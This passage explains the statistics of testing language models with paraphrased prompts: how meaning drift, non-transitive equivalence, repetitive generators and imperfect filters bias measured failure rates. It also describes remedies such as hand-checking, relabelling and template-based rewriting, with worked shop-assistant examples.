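| Use a synonym | "bought" → "acquired" | 95% |
| Switch between active and passive | "Pat loves Chris" → "Chris is loved by Pat" | 85% |
| Use a more general or specific term | "this weekend" → "this Saturday" | 80% |
| Change the modality | "must buy" → "bought" | 80% |
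| Replace an event with its possible result | "is in talks to buy" → "bought" | 70% |
| Swap a device and the person using it | "The pilot took off" → "The plane took off" | 30% |

Each percentage is based on only 20 judgements, so the ranking is approximate. The examples matter more, because several would be unsafe to use in a test. A customer who writes "I must return this kettle" needs instructions, while one who writes "I returned this kettle" probably wants to know about the refund.

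Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning*, review several definitions of paraphrase. One requires each text to entail the other, and another allows one text to contain only part of the other's meaning. They start from quasi-paraphrase, and their own list of 24 types includes adding new details and changing "bought" to "intends to buy". A program trained to recognise paraphrases from such pairs would learn to accept changes that a tester should reject.

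### The conditions that paraphrase breaks

An exact symmetry, as defined earlier, must meet four conditions. Each rewriting in the set must turn a prompt into another prompt in the same behaviour (*closure*). For each rewriting, the set must include one that undoes it (*inverse*). Applying two rewritings in a row must have the same effect as applying some single rewriting in the set (*composition*). Finally, the correct response must stay the same or change in a known way.

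Strict instructions don't guarantee closure. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether models attend first to a living subject or to an object. To check the effect of wording, a model paraphrased all 285 prompts, with instructions to keep every number, the setting and the order of the options, and to add no new hazards. Two other models then compared each paraphrase with its original, and 262 prompts remained, a loss of 8%. Some of the rejected paraphrases may have been sound, since the comparing models can make mistakes. The authors also inspected 50 paraphrases and found no changes of meaning, but by the formula given earlier, that result is compatible with a drift of up to 5.8%. The filtering seems to have worked well enough for that study's purpose, as four models showed no reliable change in behaviour on the accepted paraphrases.

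Closure also assumes that a prompt either belongs to a behaviour or doesn't, but people often see equivalence as a matter of degree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Claude 3 Opus to write four variants of the instructions given to models that grade other models' work. After reviewers checked that the variants kept the intended meaning, three annotators rated each pair on whether both versions required the same task. The average score was 76 out of 100. The paper treats this as high equivalence, but a tester still has to decide how low the score can be before two prompts no longer belong to the same behaviour.

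The inverse condition fails whenever a paraphrase drops a detail. Suppose one customer writes that a parcel was due on Saturday, another writes that it was due on Sunday, and a paraphraser changes both to "at the weekend". The two prompts are now identical, so no rewriting can turn each back into its original. If today is Monday and the shop investigates only parcels more than one day late, the first customer qualifies and the second doesn't, but nobody can tell from the paraphrase which reply is right.

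In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly paraphrase their own output and measured how easily each text could be predicted from its paraphrase. The human-written originals were hard to predict, but after several rounds, predicting a text from its paraphrase was nearly as easy as predicting the paraphrase from the text. The first paraphrase was therefore much harder to undo than the later ones. This doesn't prove that it lost any meaning, because a person's unusual choice of words is hard to guess even from a faithful paraphrase.

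Composing paraphrases does not always produce a paraphrase, because small changes in meaning add up. Bhagat and Hovy give the chain "slim", "slender", "skinny", in which each word is close to the next, but the last is much less flattering than the first. In one of the chains in Wang and Li's study, the original paragraph ends by calling Australia "the best country in the world". By the third round of paraphrasing, this has become "one of the finest places", which is a weaker claim. The first round had already changed goods "made right here" into products "available right here", so a fact-checker would need different evidence for the two versions.

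Suppose that 97% of paraphrases preserve what a prompt asks, and that errors are independent and never cancel out. If each paraphrase is made from the previous one, about 94% (0.97²) of prompts still ask what the original asked after two steps, 74% (0.97¹⁰) after ten, and fewer than 5% after 100. Making ten paraphrases directly from the original, each with a 3% chance of drift, is therefore safer than making a chain of ten. The Burnside process can't avoid chaining because it reaches each new prompt from the previous one, so a version that used paraphrases would gradually drift out of the behaviour.

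Even a paraphrase that keeps every fact can change the correct response. Bhagat and Hovy count "their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" as paraphrases. If the prompt asks how many students fit in a bus, the answer is 40 either way. If it asks whether the writer is criticising the school, the answer is probably no for the first version and yes for the second. Whether a paraphrase preserves the correct response therefore also depends on the question, so a tester can't approve a list of synonyms once and use it in every prompt.

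Developers sometimes want a model to respond differently when a prompt is reworded. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to give equivalent outputs to equivalent prompts, but notes that much of a model's usefulness comes from inferring things about the user and responding accordingly. It asks for consistency across groups of users only on some sets of prompts. Someone has to choose those sets, and the choice determines which rewritings count as symmetries.

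Omissions can also change the correct answer. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewrote passages from BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes. Some passages contain the information needed to answer the question. In others it is missing, and the correct answer is "unknown". When GPT-4o switched passages between active and passive voice, it often left out large parts of those that contained the information. If the omitted part was needed to settle the question, the correct answer became "unknown", and a tester using the old answer key would mark that answer as a failure. Annotators judged that about 7% of GPT-4o's synonym versions and 13% of DeepSeek-V3's also changed the meaning.

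### How chains of matches merge behaviours

"Asks the same thing as" isn't transitive, as chains of paraphrases like the one from "slim" to "skinny" show. It therefore isn't an equivalence relation, and dividing the prompts into behaviours takes further decisions. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their entailment test isn't strictly transitive either. It sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent, so the groups might depend on the order of the comparisons, though they found no noticeable problem in practice.

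The effect of order is easy to see with three messages to the shop:

- A: "I'm sending back the broken kettle and want a refund."
- B: "I want my money back for the kettle."
- C: "I want to dispute the charge for the kettle."

Suppose a lenient judge accepts texts A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. The entailment program compares each new text only with a group's first member. If the program starts with A, then B joins A's group and C forms its own. If it starts with B, all three end up in one group.

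Another method compares every pair of texts and puts two in the same group whenever a chain of matches connects them. A single false match can then merge two whole behaviours. The shop has 90 wordings for returning a damaged item and 10 for disputing a charge, which makes 900 pairs with one text from each. If the judge wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of these pairs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or 59%. The merger would lower the behaviour-weighted rate from 15.75% to about 5.7%, as calculated earlier. Collecting ten times as many wordings for each behaviour would raise the number of pairs to 90,000 and make a merger almost certain.

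Requiring every pair in a group to match can instead split up wordings that belong together. The 90 wordings for returns form 4,005 pairs, so a judge that wrongly rejects 3% of true matches would reject about 120 of them.

*ComQA* (Abujabal, Saha Roy and colleagues, 2018) tested whether human judgements of paraphrase are transitive. It started with questions that users of WikiAnswers, a question-and-answer website, had marked as duplicates. One cluster mixed questions about the name of Henry VII's eldest son, the name of his second son and the date of the eldest son's death. Paid annotators compared pairs of questions, and their judgements split about 2,100 clusters into 6,400.

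To reduce the work, Abujabal and colleagues joined any clusters that shared a question. They then checked this shortcut by showing annotators 1,100 pairs in which both questions had matched the same third question. The annotators judged 93.5% to be paraphrases. If the two matches behind each pair are independent and equally reliable, each preserves the meaning √0.935 = 96.7% of the time, close to the 97% assumed above. Annotator error probably explains some of the remaining 6.5%, since the researchers' own judgements matched the annotators' on only 96.6% of 600 pairs.

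*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proposes a remedy that allows for such errors. It assumes that two texts match with probability p if they have the same meaning and with a different probability q if they don't. It then uses *spectral clustering*, which looks for groups with many matches inside them and few between them. If p is 97% and q is 0.1%, the shop should expect about 3,900 matches among its returns and only one between returns and disputes, so the stray match has little influence.

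This works well when the true groups are distinct and the judge makes random mistakes. It can't settle a case like message B, which really is between a return and a dispute. The shop has to either decide where B belongs, or have the assistant ask the customer which one they mean and grade it on whether it asks.

### Generators that favour a few wordings

A sample of paraphrases can be misleading even if they all preserve the meaning. A random shuffle gives each order of four options a 1 in 24 chance, but a language model writing paraphrases may repeat a few wordings and almost never produce others.

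Wang, Li and colleagues tested eight models on 1,000 English sentences. Each model paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The chains soon alternated between two similar forms. In one example, "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" became "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection", then changed back in the next round.

A periodicity score measures how closely repeated paraphrasing alternates between two texts. It is 1 minus the average *edit distance* between each text and the text two rounds earlier. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Perfect alternation would score 1. Scores for six of the models ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o at 0.81. For comparison, a direct paraphrase has an edit distance of about 0.68 from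 its source, which would score 0.32.

The alternation was hard to stop. It continued when the researchers switched between four instructions or four models, and when they made the output as random as they could without producing nonsense. A detailed instruction to vary vocabulary and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. Swapping words in 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it only to 0.73.

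The standard set-up probably overstates the problem for a tester who samples at random, because the model wrote ten paraphrases each round and only the most probable one went on to the next round. Choosing one at random weakened the alternation with little loss of meaning. Choosing the least predictable one weakened it further but changed the meaning more.

Later work found similar patterns. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) ran chains for 50 rounds. Models that always chose the most probable next word usually settled into a fixed text or a short cycle after a few steps, and random sampling delayed this. The final texts differed between models, which suggests that testers can get more variety by using several generators, although switching models didn't break the cycles in Wang and Li's experiments. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*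 (2025) compared two tasks on the same model. Repeated paraphrasing made the texts more similar, while repeated negation kept them changing, so the narrowing depends on the task as well as the model.

Variety can be limited even without long chains. Tahmasebi and Weber compared paraphrases of their graph problems with exact rewritings. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the paraphrases, only 9 of 24 were kept, and many of those were near duplicates. Using them was no better than running one wording repeatedly. Paraphrases by Phi-4-mini, a model from another family, helped, but Qwen still scored lower on them than on exact rewritings of the same graphs. They attribute this gap partly to drift and partly to harder wordings.

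Drawing more paraphrases from the same generator doesn't remove this bias. If a request has 100 wordings and the generator produces five of them 90% of the time, a system that fails only on the other 95 will look more reliable than it is.

It's also unclear what an even sample of paraphrases would be. There is no agreed list of the possible wordings of a request, and their number grows rapidly with length. If every sentence can take two forms, a one-sentence request has two wordings, while the same request padded out to ten sentences has 1,024. An even sample of all these wordings would consist mostly of long-winded prompts that few people would write. For most tests, it makes more sense to sample from the wordings that users choose.

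Chataigner and colleagues built their method, AUGMENT, around that target because paraphrases written without constraints are distributed differently from users' own wordings. They used linguistic research to define five kinds of change: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive, a more formal style, and African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to five versions of each passage for each kind. Annotators checked whether the versions followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded realistic, and accepted 64% to 92% of them, depending on the model and the kind of change.

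The two generators produced very different mixes of paraphrases. Both wrote an average of 5.0 synonym versions per passage, but GPT-4o wrote only 1.1 in African American English, while DeepSeek-V3 wrote 4.4. If a tester pooled all the versions before filtering, African American English would make up 7% of GPT-4o's sample and 20% of DeepSeek-V3's. A tester can avoid this by fixing the share of each kind of change first, as in stratified sampling. Chataigner and colleagues reported results separately for each kind. For each passage, they used one version chosen at random from those that passed the automatic filters, or the original if none did.

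Across nine models, the paraphrases generally made accuracy lower or more variable. Synonyms shifted one measure of bias in Gemma 3 12B by up to 8 percentage points. The paraphrasing rules make the sample more realistic, but they came from published descriptions of language rather than a sample of users' messages, so the results still aren't weighted by how often users choose each kind of wording.

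### Do rewritings behave like a group inside a model?

The best evidence for treating rewritings as a group comes from Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*. They model testing as a game in which an evaluator and a developer both create new prompts by transforming old ones, and they assume that these transformations form a group action. To check this assumption, they studied the embeddings of prompts in seven language models before and after 13 rewritings that changed a request's surface form, such as its layout or style, but kept its intent.

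For each rewriting, they fitted a simple formula. If x is the embedding of the original prompt, the embedding of the rewritten prompt should be about

αx + b

where α is a single number that stretches or shrinks the embedding, and b is a fixed shift. On prompts left out of the fitting, this formula explained 81% to 90% of the variation, depending on the model.

The formula also predicts that the reverse rewriting should produce a shift in the opposite direction, because undoing the formula means subtracting b and dividing by α. The researchers scored six pairs of rewritings, in which one was designed to remove what the other had added. Exactly opposite shifts would score 1, and the lowest score in any model was 0.887. However, the score doesn't measure the size of the shifts or whether the two values of α cancel. Ordinary paraphrases also don't come with a matching rewriting designed to undo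 them.

For two rewritings in a row, R and then L, the formula gives

αL(αR x + bR) + bL = αLαR x + αL bR + bL

The α of the combined rewriting should therefore be the product of the separate α values. In Llama-3.1-8B, one product was 0.780, and the value fitted directly to the combined rewriting was 0.785. Across two combinations and seven models, the difference ranged from 0.3% to 6.4%. But the formula explained only about 55% of the variation for combined rewritings, so these values describe their effect much less completely.

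The weakest result came from a rewriting that undoes itself when applied twice. The researchers represented it by a rotation or reflection of the embeddings and measured how close two applications came to changing nothing. The median score was 0.52, where 1 would be an exact match. They had no proper baseline for chance and called their reading of this result "suggestive". Because the rewriting reverses exactly on the text itself, the score reflects how the models represent the prompts and doesn't show that the rewriting breaks the inverse condition.

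Some of the close agreement may come from simple arithmetic. The main inverse and composition tests used an average over all the *tokens* in a prompt, which are the pieces of text that a model processes, taken from an early layer of the model. Suppose a prompt has 60 tokens with average x, and a rewriting adds the same 20 tokens, with average w, to every prompt. If processing the tokens together changes them little, the new average is

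(60x + 20w) / 80 = 0.75x + 0.25w

Adding fixed text to a prompt acts as a stretch and a shift, and two such additions obey the composition law whatever the text says. Even a fixed sentence that cancelled the whole request would fit the law equally well. Added text can't be the whole explanation, because some of the rewritings rephrase the prompt instead.

The inverse law also failed closer to the output. At the last token in the final layer, which a model uses to predict the next token, the lowest score was negative in four of the seven models, meaning that each of the four had at least one pair of shifts that should have been opposite but pointed partly in the same direction.

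These experiments recorded embeddings but generated no answers, so they can't show whether a model answers the original and rewritten prompts equally well. Even a perfect group structure in the embeddings wouldn't show whether both prompts have the same correct response, because that depends on the task. To check this, a tester has to compare the two prompts under the grading rule.

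## The error that approximate symmetry adds to a failure rate

Suppose a customer asks the shop to investigate a parcel that is three days late, and a paraphrase leaves out the delay. Under the shop's one-day rule, a good assistant should now ask when the parcel was due. A tester who still uses the original grading rule, which says to open an investigation, will mark that reply as a failure. Such drifted prompts distort the measured failure rate by an amount that a short formula gives.

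### The drift formula

Let d be the drift in a set of rewritten prompts. Let p be the failure rate on faithful rewordings, which is what the tester wants to know. Let q be the share of drifted prompts that the tester marks as failures under the original rule. On average, the measured failure rate is

(1 − d)p + dq

and the bias, which is the measured rate minus the true one, is

d(q − p)

The table uses a drift of 5% and a q of 30%.

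| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of measured failures that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.5% | 7% |
| 1% | 2.45% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 94% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 100% |

Drift hardly affects the estimate when a system fails often, but it can exceed the true failure rate when failures are rare. With these values, even a system that never fails gets an estimated failure rate of 1.5%, so the test can't show that any system is more reliable than that.

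Running more tests reduces the standard error but not the bias. At a true rate of 1%, the bias is 1.45 percentage points, and the standard error falls to that size after about 114 independent tests. At a true rate of 20%, the bias is only half a point, and the standard error takes about 6,500 tests to fall that far. With 10,000 tests and a true rate of 1%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1% to 2.8%, which excludes the true rate.

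Drift can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a test consists of harmful requests, and the paraphraser makes a fifth of them harmless. The system answers those harmlessly and the tester marks them as passes, so q is zero. The test then measures a true failure rate of 10% as 8%.

When two systems face the same prompts, their values of q may be similar, in which case most of the bias cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other. True rates of 1% and 0.1% differ by 0.9 percentage points, and the measured rates differ by 0.855. The ratio of the measured rates is much less reliable, because the first system fails ten times as often as the second but appears to fail only about one and a half times as often.

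The value of q may also differ between systems, which can give the more careful system a higher measured failure rate. Suppose system A reads every detail and fails on 1% of faithful rewordings. It answers drifted prompts as they are now written, so the tester marks 90% of those answers wrong. System B fails on 3% of faithful rewordings but often overlooks the changed detail and gives the old answer, so its q is 40%. With 5% drift, A's measured rate is 5.45% and B's is 4.85%, so the worse system ranks higher.

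Measures based on the worst wording are even more sensitive. If each paraphrase independently has a 1.5% chance of causing a false alarm, a perfect system will appear to fail at least one of ten paraphrases for 14% of behaviours.

### What averaging does when the symmetry is inexact

In their work on data augmentation, Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, the *approximate invariance lemma*. It applies to any quantity measured on data, such as a test result scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The lemma uses the *Wasserstein-1 distance* to compare the distribution of results on the original prompts with the distribution after each rewriting. If we picture the two distributions as piles of earth, this is the least average distance we would have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other. For pass-or-fail results, it is the difference between the two failure rates.

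By the first part of the lemma, averaging over the rewritings shifts the mean by at most the average of these distances. If the original prompts fail at the same rate as faithful rewordings, the distance in the example above is d × |q − p|, or 1.45 points at a true rate of 1%, so the bound equals the actual bias. The bound can also be larger than the bias. If half the rewritings raise the measured rate by two points and half lower it by two, the errors cancel, but the bound is still two points.

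The second part of the lemma guarantees that averaging still removes the variance within orbits, up to an allowance for the inexact symmetry. For pass-or-fail results, the allowance is four times the average distance. Suppose the true rate is 20% and 40% of the variance lies within orbits. Full averaging then removes about 0.065 of a total variance of 0.163. This is more than the allowance of 0.02, so the lemma guarantees an improvement on the original wordings. At a true rate of 1%, the allowance is 0.058, more than twice the total variance, so the lemma doesn't guarantee an improvement.

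Paraphrasing helps only when the saving in variance outweighs the added bias. Suppose a tester can test each of 200 behaviours with either one checked wording or ten unchecked paraphrases, with the same drift and the same 40% of variance within orbits. At a true rate of 20%, the ten paraphrases reduce the typical error from 2.8 points to 2.3. At a true rate of 1%, they increase it from 0.7 points to about 1.6. Because of this trade-off, Chen and colleagues warn that data augmentation "may not always be beneficial" without exact symmetry.

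The theory of orbits also stops applying, because the transformations that change a function by at most ε usually don't form a group unless ε is zero, as Petrache and Trivedi (2023) note in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*.

### False alarms in metamorphic testing

Software engineers have long used *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output stays the same or changes as it should. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 report and illustrates it with squaring. A number and its negative have the same square, so a program that gives different answers for them must be wrong. Negating a number and comparing two numbers are exact operations, but when the inputs and outputs are text, either the change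 or the comparison can be wrong.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 such relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. One is that paraphrasing a text shouldn't change the model's conclusion about it. The study ran 561,267 tests across four tasks on the now-old models GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of tests on average, with rates from 0% to 80% depending on the relation.

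The researchers then inspected 937 violations and judged about 62% of them to be real faults. Multiplying the 18% violation rate by 62% suggests that the models were truly inconsistent in about 11% of tests. This estimate is rough because the inspectors took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, however many the combination had. False alarms also occur when testing other language software. In earlier studies, they made up between 0% and 57% of the reported failures.

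Faulty rewriting was the most common cause of false alarms. In one case, a program that was supposed to add a spelling mistake changed "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from mistakes in comparing the outputs, which are grading errors rather than drift. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms arose because the comparison program failed to match two replies that both meant "unknown".

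Repeating a test doesn't reveal which failures are false. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 violating tests nine times. Among the violations they had classified by hand, 46% of the false alarms from faulty rewriting recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense because when faulty rewriting changes a question's correct answer, the model's answer should change every time. Keeping only the failures that recur in every run would therefore more than double the ratio of these false alarms to real faults.

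A high violation rate doesn't necessarily indicate drift either. The 80% rate came from swapping two people or things in a one-way relation, which should reverse the answer, for example from "parent of" to "child of". Cho and colleagues list this swap among the tests that find many failures with few false alarms.

Even without false alarms, a violation rate is not a failure rate, because a model that makes the same mistake on both versions of an input passes the test. In about 27% of the tests, the outputs satisfied the relation although the answer to the original input was wrong according to the dataset's labels.

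Terragni recommends using these tests to watch for changes in the failure rate when developers alter a model or its prompt. This works if d and q stay the same, because by the formula the measured change is then (1 − d) times the true change, or 95% of it at 5% drift. The main risk is that the new version is more sensitive to details in the prompt. If its q rises from 30% to 60% while its true failure rate stays at 1%, the measured rate rises from 2.45% to 3.95%, which looks like a serious deterioration.

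### Paraphrased graph problems

Tahmasebi and Weber measured drift, the chance that a rewording changes the correct answer, on their graph problems, where a program can check much of the meaning. Phi-4-mini wrote 24 rewordings of each graph's description, while the question stayed word for word the same. A second call to a model then extracted the list of connections from each rewording, and the researchers kept only the rewordings whose list matched the original exactly.

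By this check, 88% of rewordings preserved the graph when it had 12 nodes and 67% did when it had 24, so the estimated drift is 12% and 33%. These figures probably overstate the drift for some questions. If a rewording replaces one connection with another, the check rejects it even though the number of connections is still right. The second call may also misread a faithful description, particularly a long one.

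Because drift rises with graph size, it can make a system look worse at harder problems than it is. If every rejected rewording changed the answer, a perfect system's correct answers to the altered problems would be counted as wrong because they wouldn't match the old answer key. Without a filter, its measured failure rate would be 12% on the small graphs and 33% on the large ones. The increase would come from the paraphraser's difficulty with long descriptions.

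The gap between paraphrases and exact rewritings remained after this filter. When Qwen2.5-7B counted the connections in 24-node graphs, its combined answers were 87% accurate over the surviving paraphrases and 100% accurate over exact rewritings of the same graphs. When it judged whether 12-node graphs were connected, the figures were 79% and 94%. The experiment can't separate the effect of harder wording from that of drift, but harder wording may explain more of the gap, since the surviving paraphrases had passed a strict check. If so, the lower accuracy is a real property of the model.

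Paraphrases still helped when no exact symmetry was available. On the smaller graphs, taking the most common answer over 16 rewordings gave the right number of connections 99% of the time, compared with 89% for 16 runs of a single rewording. But adding rewordings only brings the estimate closer to the average for the paraphraser used, which Tahmasebi and Weber describe as "only meaningful up to the drift".

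### Filtering the paraphrases

The usual remedy is a filter, often a language model that judges whether each paraphrase asks the same thing as the original. Suppose it passes a share a of the faithful rewordings and a share b of the drifted ones. The drift among the prompts that remain is

db / (db + (1 − d)a)

A filter that passes 98% of faithful rewordings and 20% of drifted ones cuts the share of drifted rewordings from 5% to about 1.1%. If q is 30% and faithful rewordings are equally likely to pass the filter whether or not the system fails on them, the test measures a true failure rate of 1% as 1.3% with the filter and 2.45% without it.

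Real filters can be less accurate. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models that classify film reviews, news stories and software issues. One of their alterations was to delete the word that most influenced the model's decision. On film reviews, this deletion changed DistilBERT's verdict 17.57% of the time, but only 1.71% after the altered texts were filtered for meaning and fluency. Much of the apparent weakness was probably drift in meaning, since a review that loses the word "superb" may no longer be favourable.

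The meaning filter was a two-way entailment test, and Chen and Besenk had human raters check 297 of its decisions. The raters judged that the original label was still correct for 245 of the altered texts and wrong for the other 52. The filter had passed 179 of the 245 (73%) and 10 of the 52 (19%). The raters agreed only moderately with one another, so their labels aren't perfect either.

The next table compares this filter with the hypothetical one above, again starting from 5% drift and a q of 30%.

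| True failure rate | No filter | Passes 98% of faithful, 20% of drifted | Passes 73% of faithful, 19% of drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.5% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 1% | 2.45% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Either filter is good enough for common failures, but when the true failure rate is 0.1%, both give a measured rate at least four times the true one.

An entailment filter can also pass a text that deserves a different label. One of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The changed text has an entailment score of 0.65, well above their passing threshold of 0.08, but few people would still call it favourable. They picked the threshold by looking at how many failures survived at each setting, and acknowledge that this may have biased the results. A tester can avoid this problem by setting the threshold before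 running the system, using a separate set of prompts that people have labelled.

A better paraphraser leaves less for the filter to remove. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 judge paraphrases of factual questions by several models. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 65% of those by Qwen2.5-3B and 99% of those by Qwen3-8B. However, Qwen3-8B's paraphrases had an average diversity score of 0.48, compared with 0.90 for Qwen2.5-3B's, and many were nearly copies of the original. Near-copies have little drift but are a weak test of sensitivity to wording. Qwen2.5-32B had 96% accepted and a diversity score of 0.89, so a tester doesn't always have to choose between fidelity and variety.

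Filters are less trustworthy when someone searches for paraphrases that cause failures. Yu and colleagues trained a model to write paraphrases that the judge accepts but that make another model answer wrongly. A paraphrase that changes the question's meaning can meet both conditions if the judge misses the change, so the training may favour changes that the judge tends to miss. On questions that GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, a single accepted paraphrase caused an error 4.5% to 9.9% of the time, depending on the dataset and the paraphraser. At least one of five did so 12% to 26% of the time. In one analysis, the failing paraphrases were about as long and as grammatically complex as the others, so length and complexity don't explain the failures, but changes in meaning still could. Yu and colleagues note that errors by the judge may affect their results.

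### How a filter can hide real failures

The main objection to filters is that they may remove the wordings that cause the most failures. A filter is more likely to reject a faithful wording if it is unusual, and the system may also be more likely to fail on it. In Chen and Besenk's check, the entailment test rejected 27% of the texts that people considered valid.

Suppose there is no drift at all, and that 10% of the wordings are unusual. The system fails on 7.3% of the unusual wordings and 0.3% of the ordinary ones, which gives an overall rate of 1%. If the filter passes 99% of the ordinary wordings and 40% of the unusual ones, the measured rate falls to 0.6%. Looking only at how many wordings the filter passes would not reveal the problem, since it still accepts 93% of them. What matters is whether it passes fewer of the wordings that cause failures. For rare failures, the measured rate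 is approximately the true rate multiplied by

(share of failing wordings that pass the filter) / (share of other wordings that pass)

which here is about 56% / 93%, or 0.6.

With 5% drift as well, and a filter that passes 20% of the drifted prompts, the measured rate would be about 0.9%. This is close to the true 1% only because the remaining false alarms happen to offset most of the hidden failures.

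Filters can also remove whole behaviours. When Tahmasebi and Weber tested the task of counting a graph's connections, none of Phi-4-mini's paraphrases survived filtering for 22 of 100 graphs with 24 nodes, so those graphs dropped out of the results. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the paraphrases, 40 dropped out. Graphs with many connections are probably harder to paraphrase, and their connections harder to count, so the remaining graphs are probably easier than the original set. A tester should at least report how many behaviours the filter removed, and can use the original wording for them.

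Adding filters makes this problem worse. Two independent filters with the pass rates from Chen and Besenk's check would together pass about 4% of the drifted prompts but only 53% of the faithful ones. In practice, the second filter may remove less drift than this, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

The tester can measure the damage by running the system on the rejected prompts too, and having people pick out the faithful ones from a random sample of them. The accepted and rejected wordings then serve as two strata. Suppose that 73% of the faithful wordings pass the filter and the system fails on 1% of them, while it fails on 3% of the faithful wordings that the filter rejected. The overall failure rate is

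0.73 × 1% + 0.27 × 3% = 1.54%

The filter then saves the tester from having to check every prompt, without deciding which wordings count.

### Checking the failures by hand

Testers can correct for drift directly, but it matters which prompts they read. In 10,000 tests with a true failure rate of 1%, a drift of 5% and a q of 30%, a tester can expect 245 measured failures, of which 95 are real and 150 come from drifted prompts. The tester can identify the 95 real failures by reading the prompts behind all 245. Dividing 95 by the 9,500 faithful prompts gives the correct rate of 1%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

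If the tester read 245 prompts at random instead, only three or four would be drifted prompts marked as failures. Subtracting an estimate based on so few cases would leave a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the failure rate.

It is still worth checking a small random sample of all the prompts, because the tester needs to know how many are faithful. This matters little when drift is 5%, since dividing the failures by all 10,000 prompts instead of the 9,500 faithful ones gives 0.95% instead of 1%. It matters more for the harmful requests described earlier, where a fifth had become harmless and the system passed all of those. Every measured failure there is real, so reading the failures leaves the rate at 8%. A random sample of prompts would show that only about 80% are still harmful, and dividing 8% by 0.80 gives the true rate of 10%.

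The people checking the prompts shouldn't see the system's replies or know which tests it failed, because they may be quicker to excuse a failure by calling the prompt unfair. The tester can mix in some prompts that the system passed, which also keeps the checkers from learning that most of the prompts they read have drifted.

Checkers make mistakes too, and the tester can correct for these if their error rates are known. Suppose a checker recognises 90% of drifted prompts and wrongly rejects 5% of faithful ones. Of the 245 prompts, the checker will call about 105 faithful, made up of 90 that are and 15 that aren't. The estimated number of faithful prompts is

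(105 − 0.10 × 245) / (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 95

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the checker recognises only 80% of drifted prompts but the tester assumes 90%, the same formula gives about 113 real failures. The tester should therefore measure the checker's accuracy on prompts that resemble the failures, for example by having a second, more careful reader review some of them.

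### Changing the answer key

A drifted prompt can still be a good test case if it has a clear correct answer, even though that answer differs from the original prompt's. The tester can relabel the prompt instead of discarding it. In the parcel example, the new grading rule would require the assistant to ask when the parcel was due.

Relabelling is easy when a program can compute the new answer. Tahmasebi and Weber rejected every rewording whose extracted list of connections differed from the original. A tester could instead count the connections in the extracted list and use that as the new answer. But the extraction may be wrong. If a faithful rewording describes 30 connections and the extracted list has only 29, relabelling replaces a correct answer with an incorrect one. It is therefore safer to relabel only when two different models extract the same list.

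The relabelled prompt may also belong to a different behaviour. A prompt with a smaller graph still tests counting, so it can stay under that behaviour. If a paraphrase turns a request to return a kettle into a complaint about a charge, the prompt should move to disputed charges, and the tester should adjust the weights so that the paraphraser's mistakes don't give disputes more influence. Some drifted prompts are too vague to have a single right answer, so the tester has to drop them or accept several answers.

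### Rewriting the facts behind the prompt

The remaining remedy is to prevent drift by never asking a model to rewrite the text. Tahmasebi and Weber point out that many rewritings are exact symmetries if the tester applies them to the structured object behind the prompt and then converts the result to text in a fixed way. For a graph, this object is the list of nodes and connections, and a program that rewrites the list can't lose a connection.

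The shop could do something similar by storing each request as a record. For a late parcel, the record would hold the item, the due date, today's date and what the customer wants. People write a set of templates for each behaviour, and a program fills them in. With 30 templates for each of the shop's four behaviours, someone has to check 120 templates once, however many prompts the program produces. But each mistake affects more prompts. If one of the 30 templates for late parcels leaves out the due date, every prompt made from it has drifted. That is 3.3% of the behaviour's prompts if the program uses the templates equally often.

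Exact rewriting covers only the formats that the tester thought of, and accuracy can depend heavily on the format. Tahmasebi and Weber described graphs with 16 nodes to Qwen2.5-7B either as a list of connections or as a list of each node's neighbours. A single run counted the connections correctly 81% of the time with the first format but only 15% with the second, because every connection then appears twice. When the task was to count one node's neighbours, accuracy was 59% with the first format and 95% with the second. A program can convert either format into the other without error, so a tester who thinks of both can include both and still have no drift.

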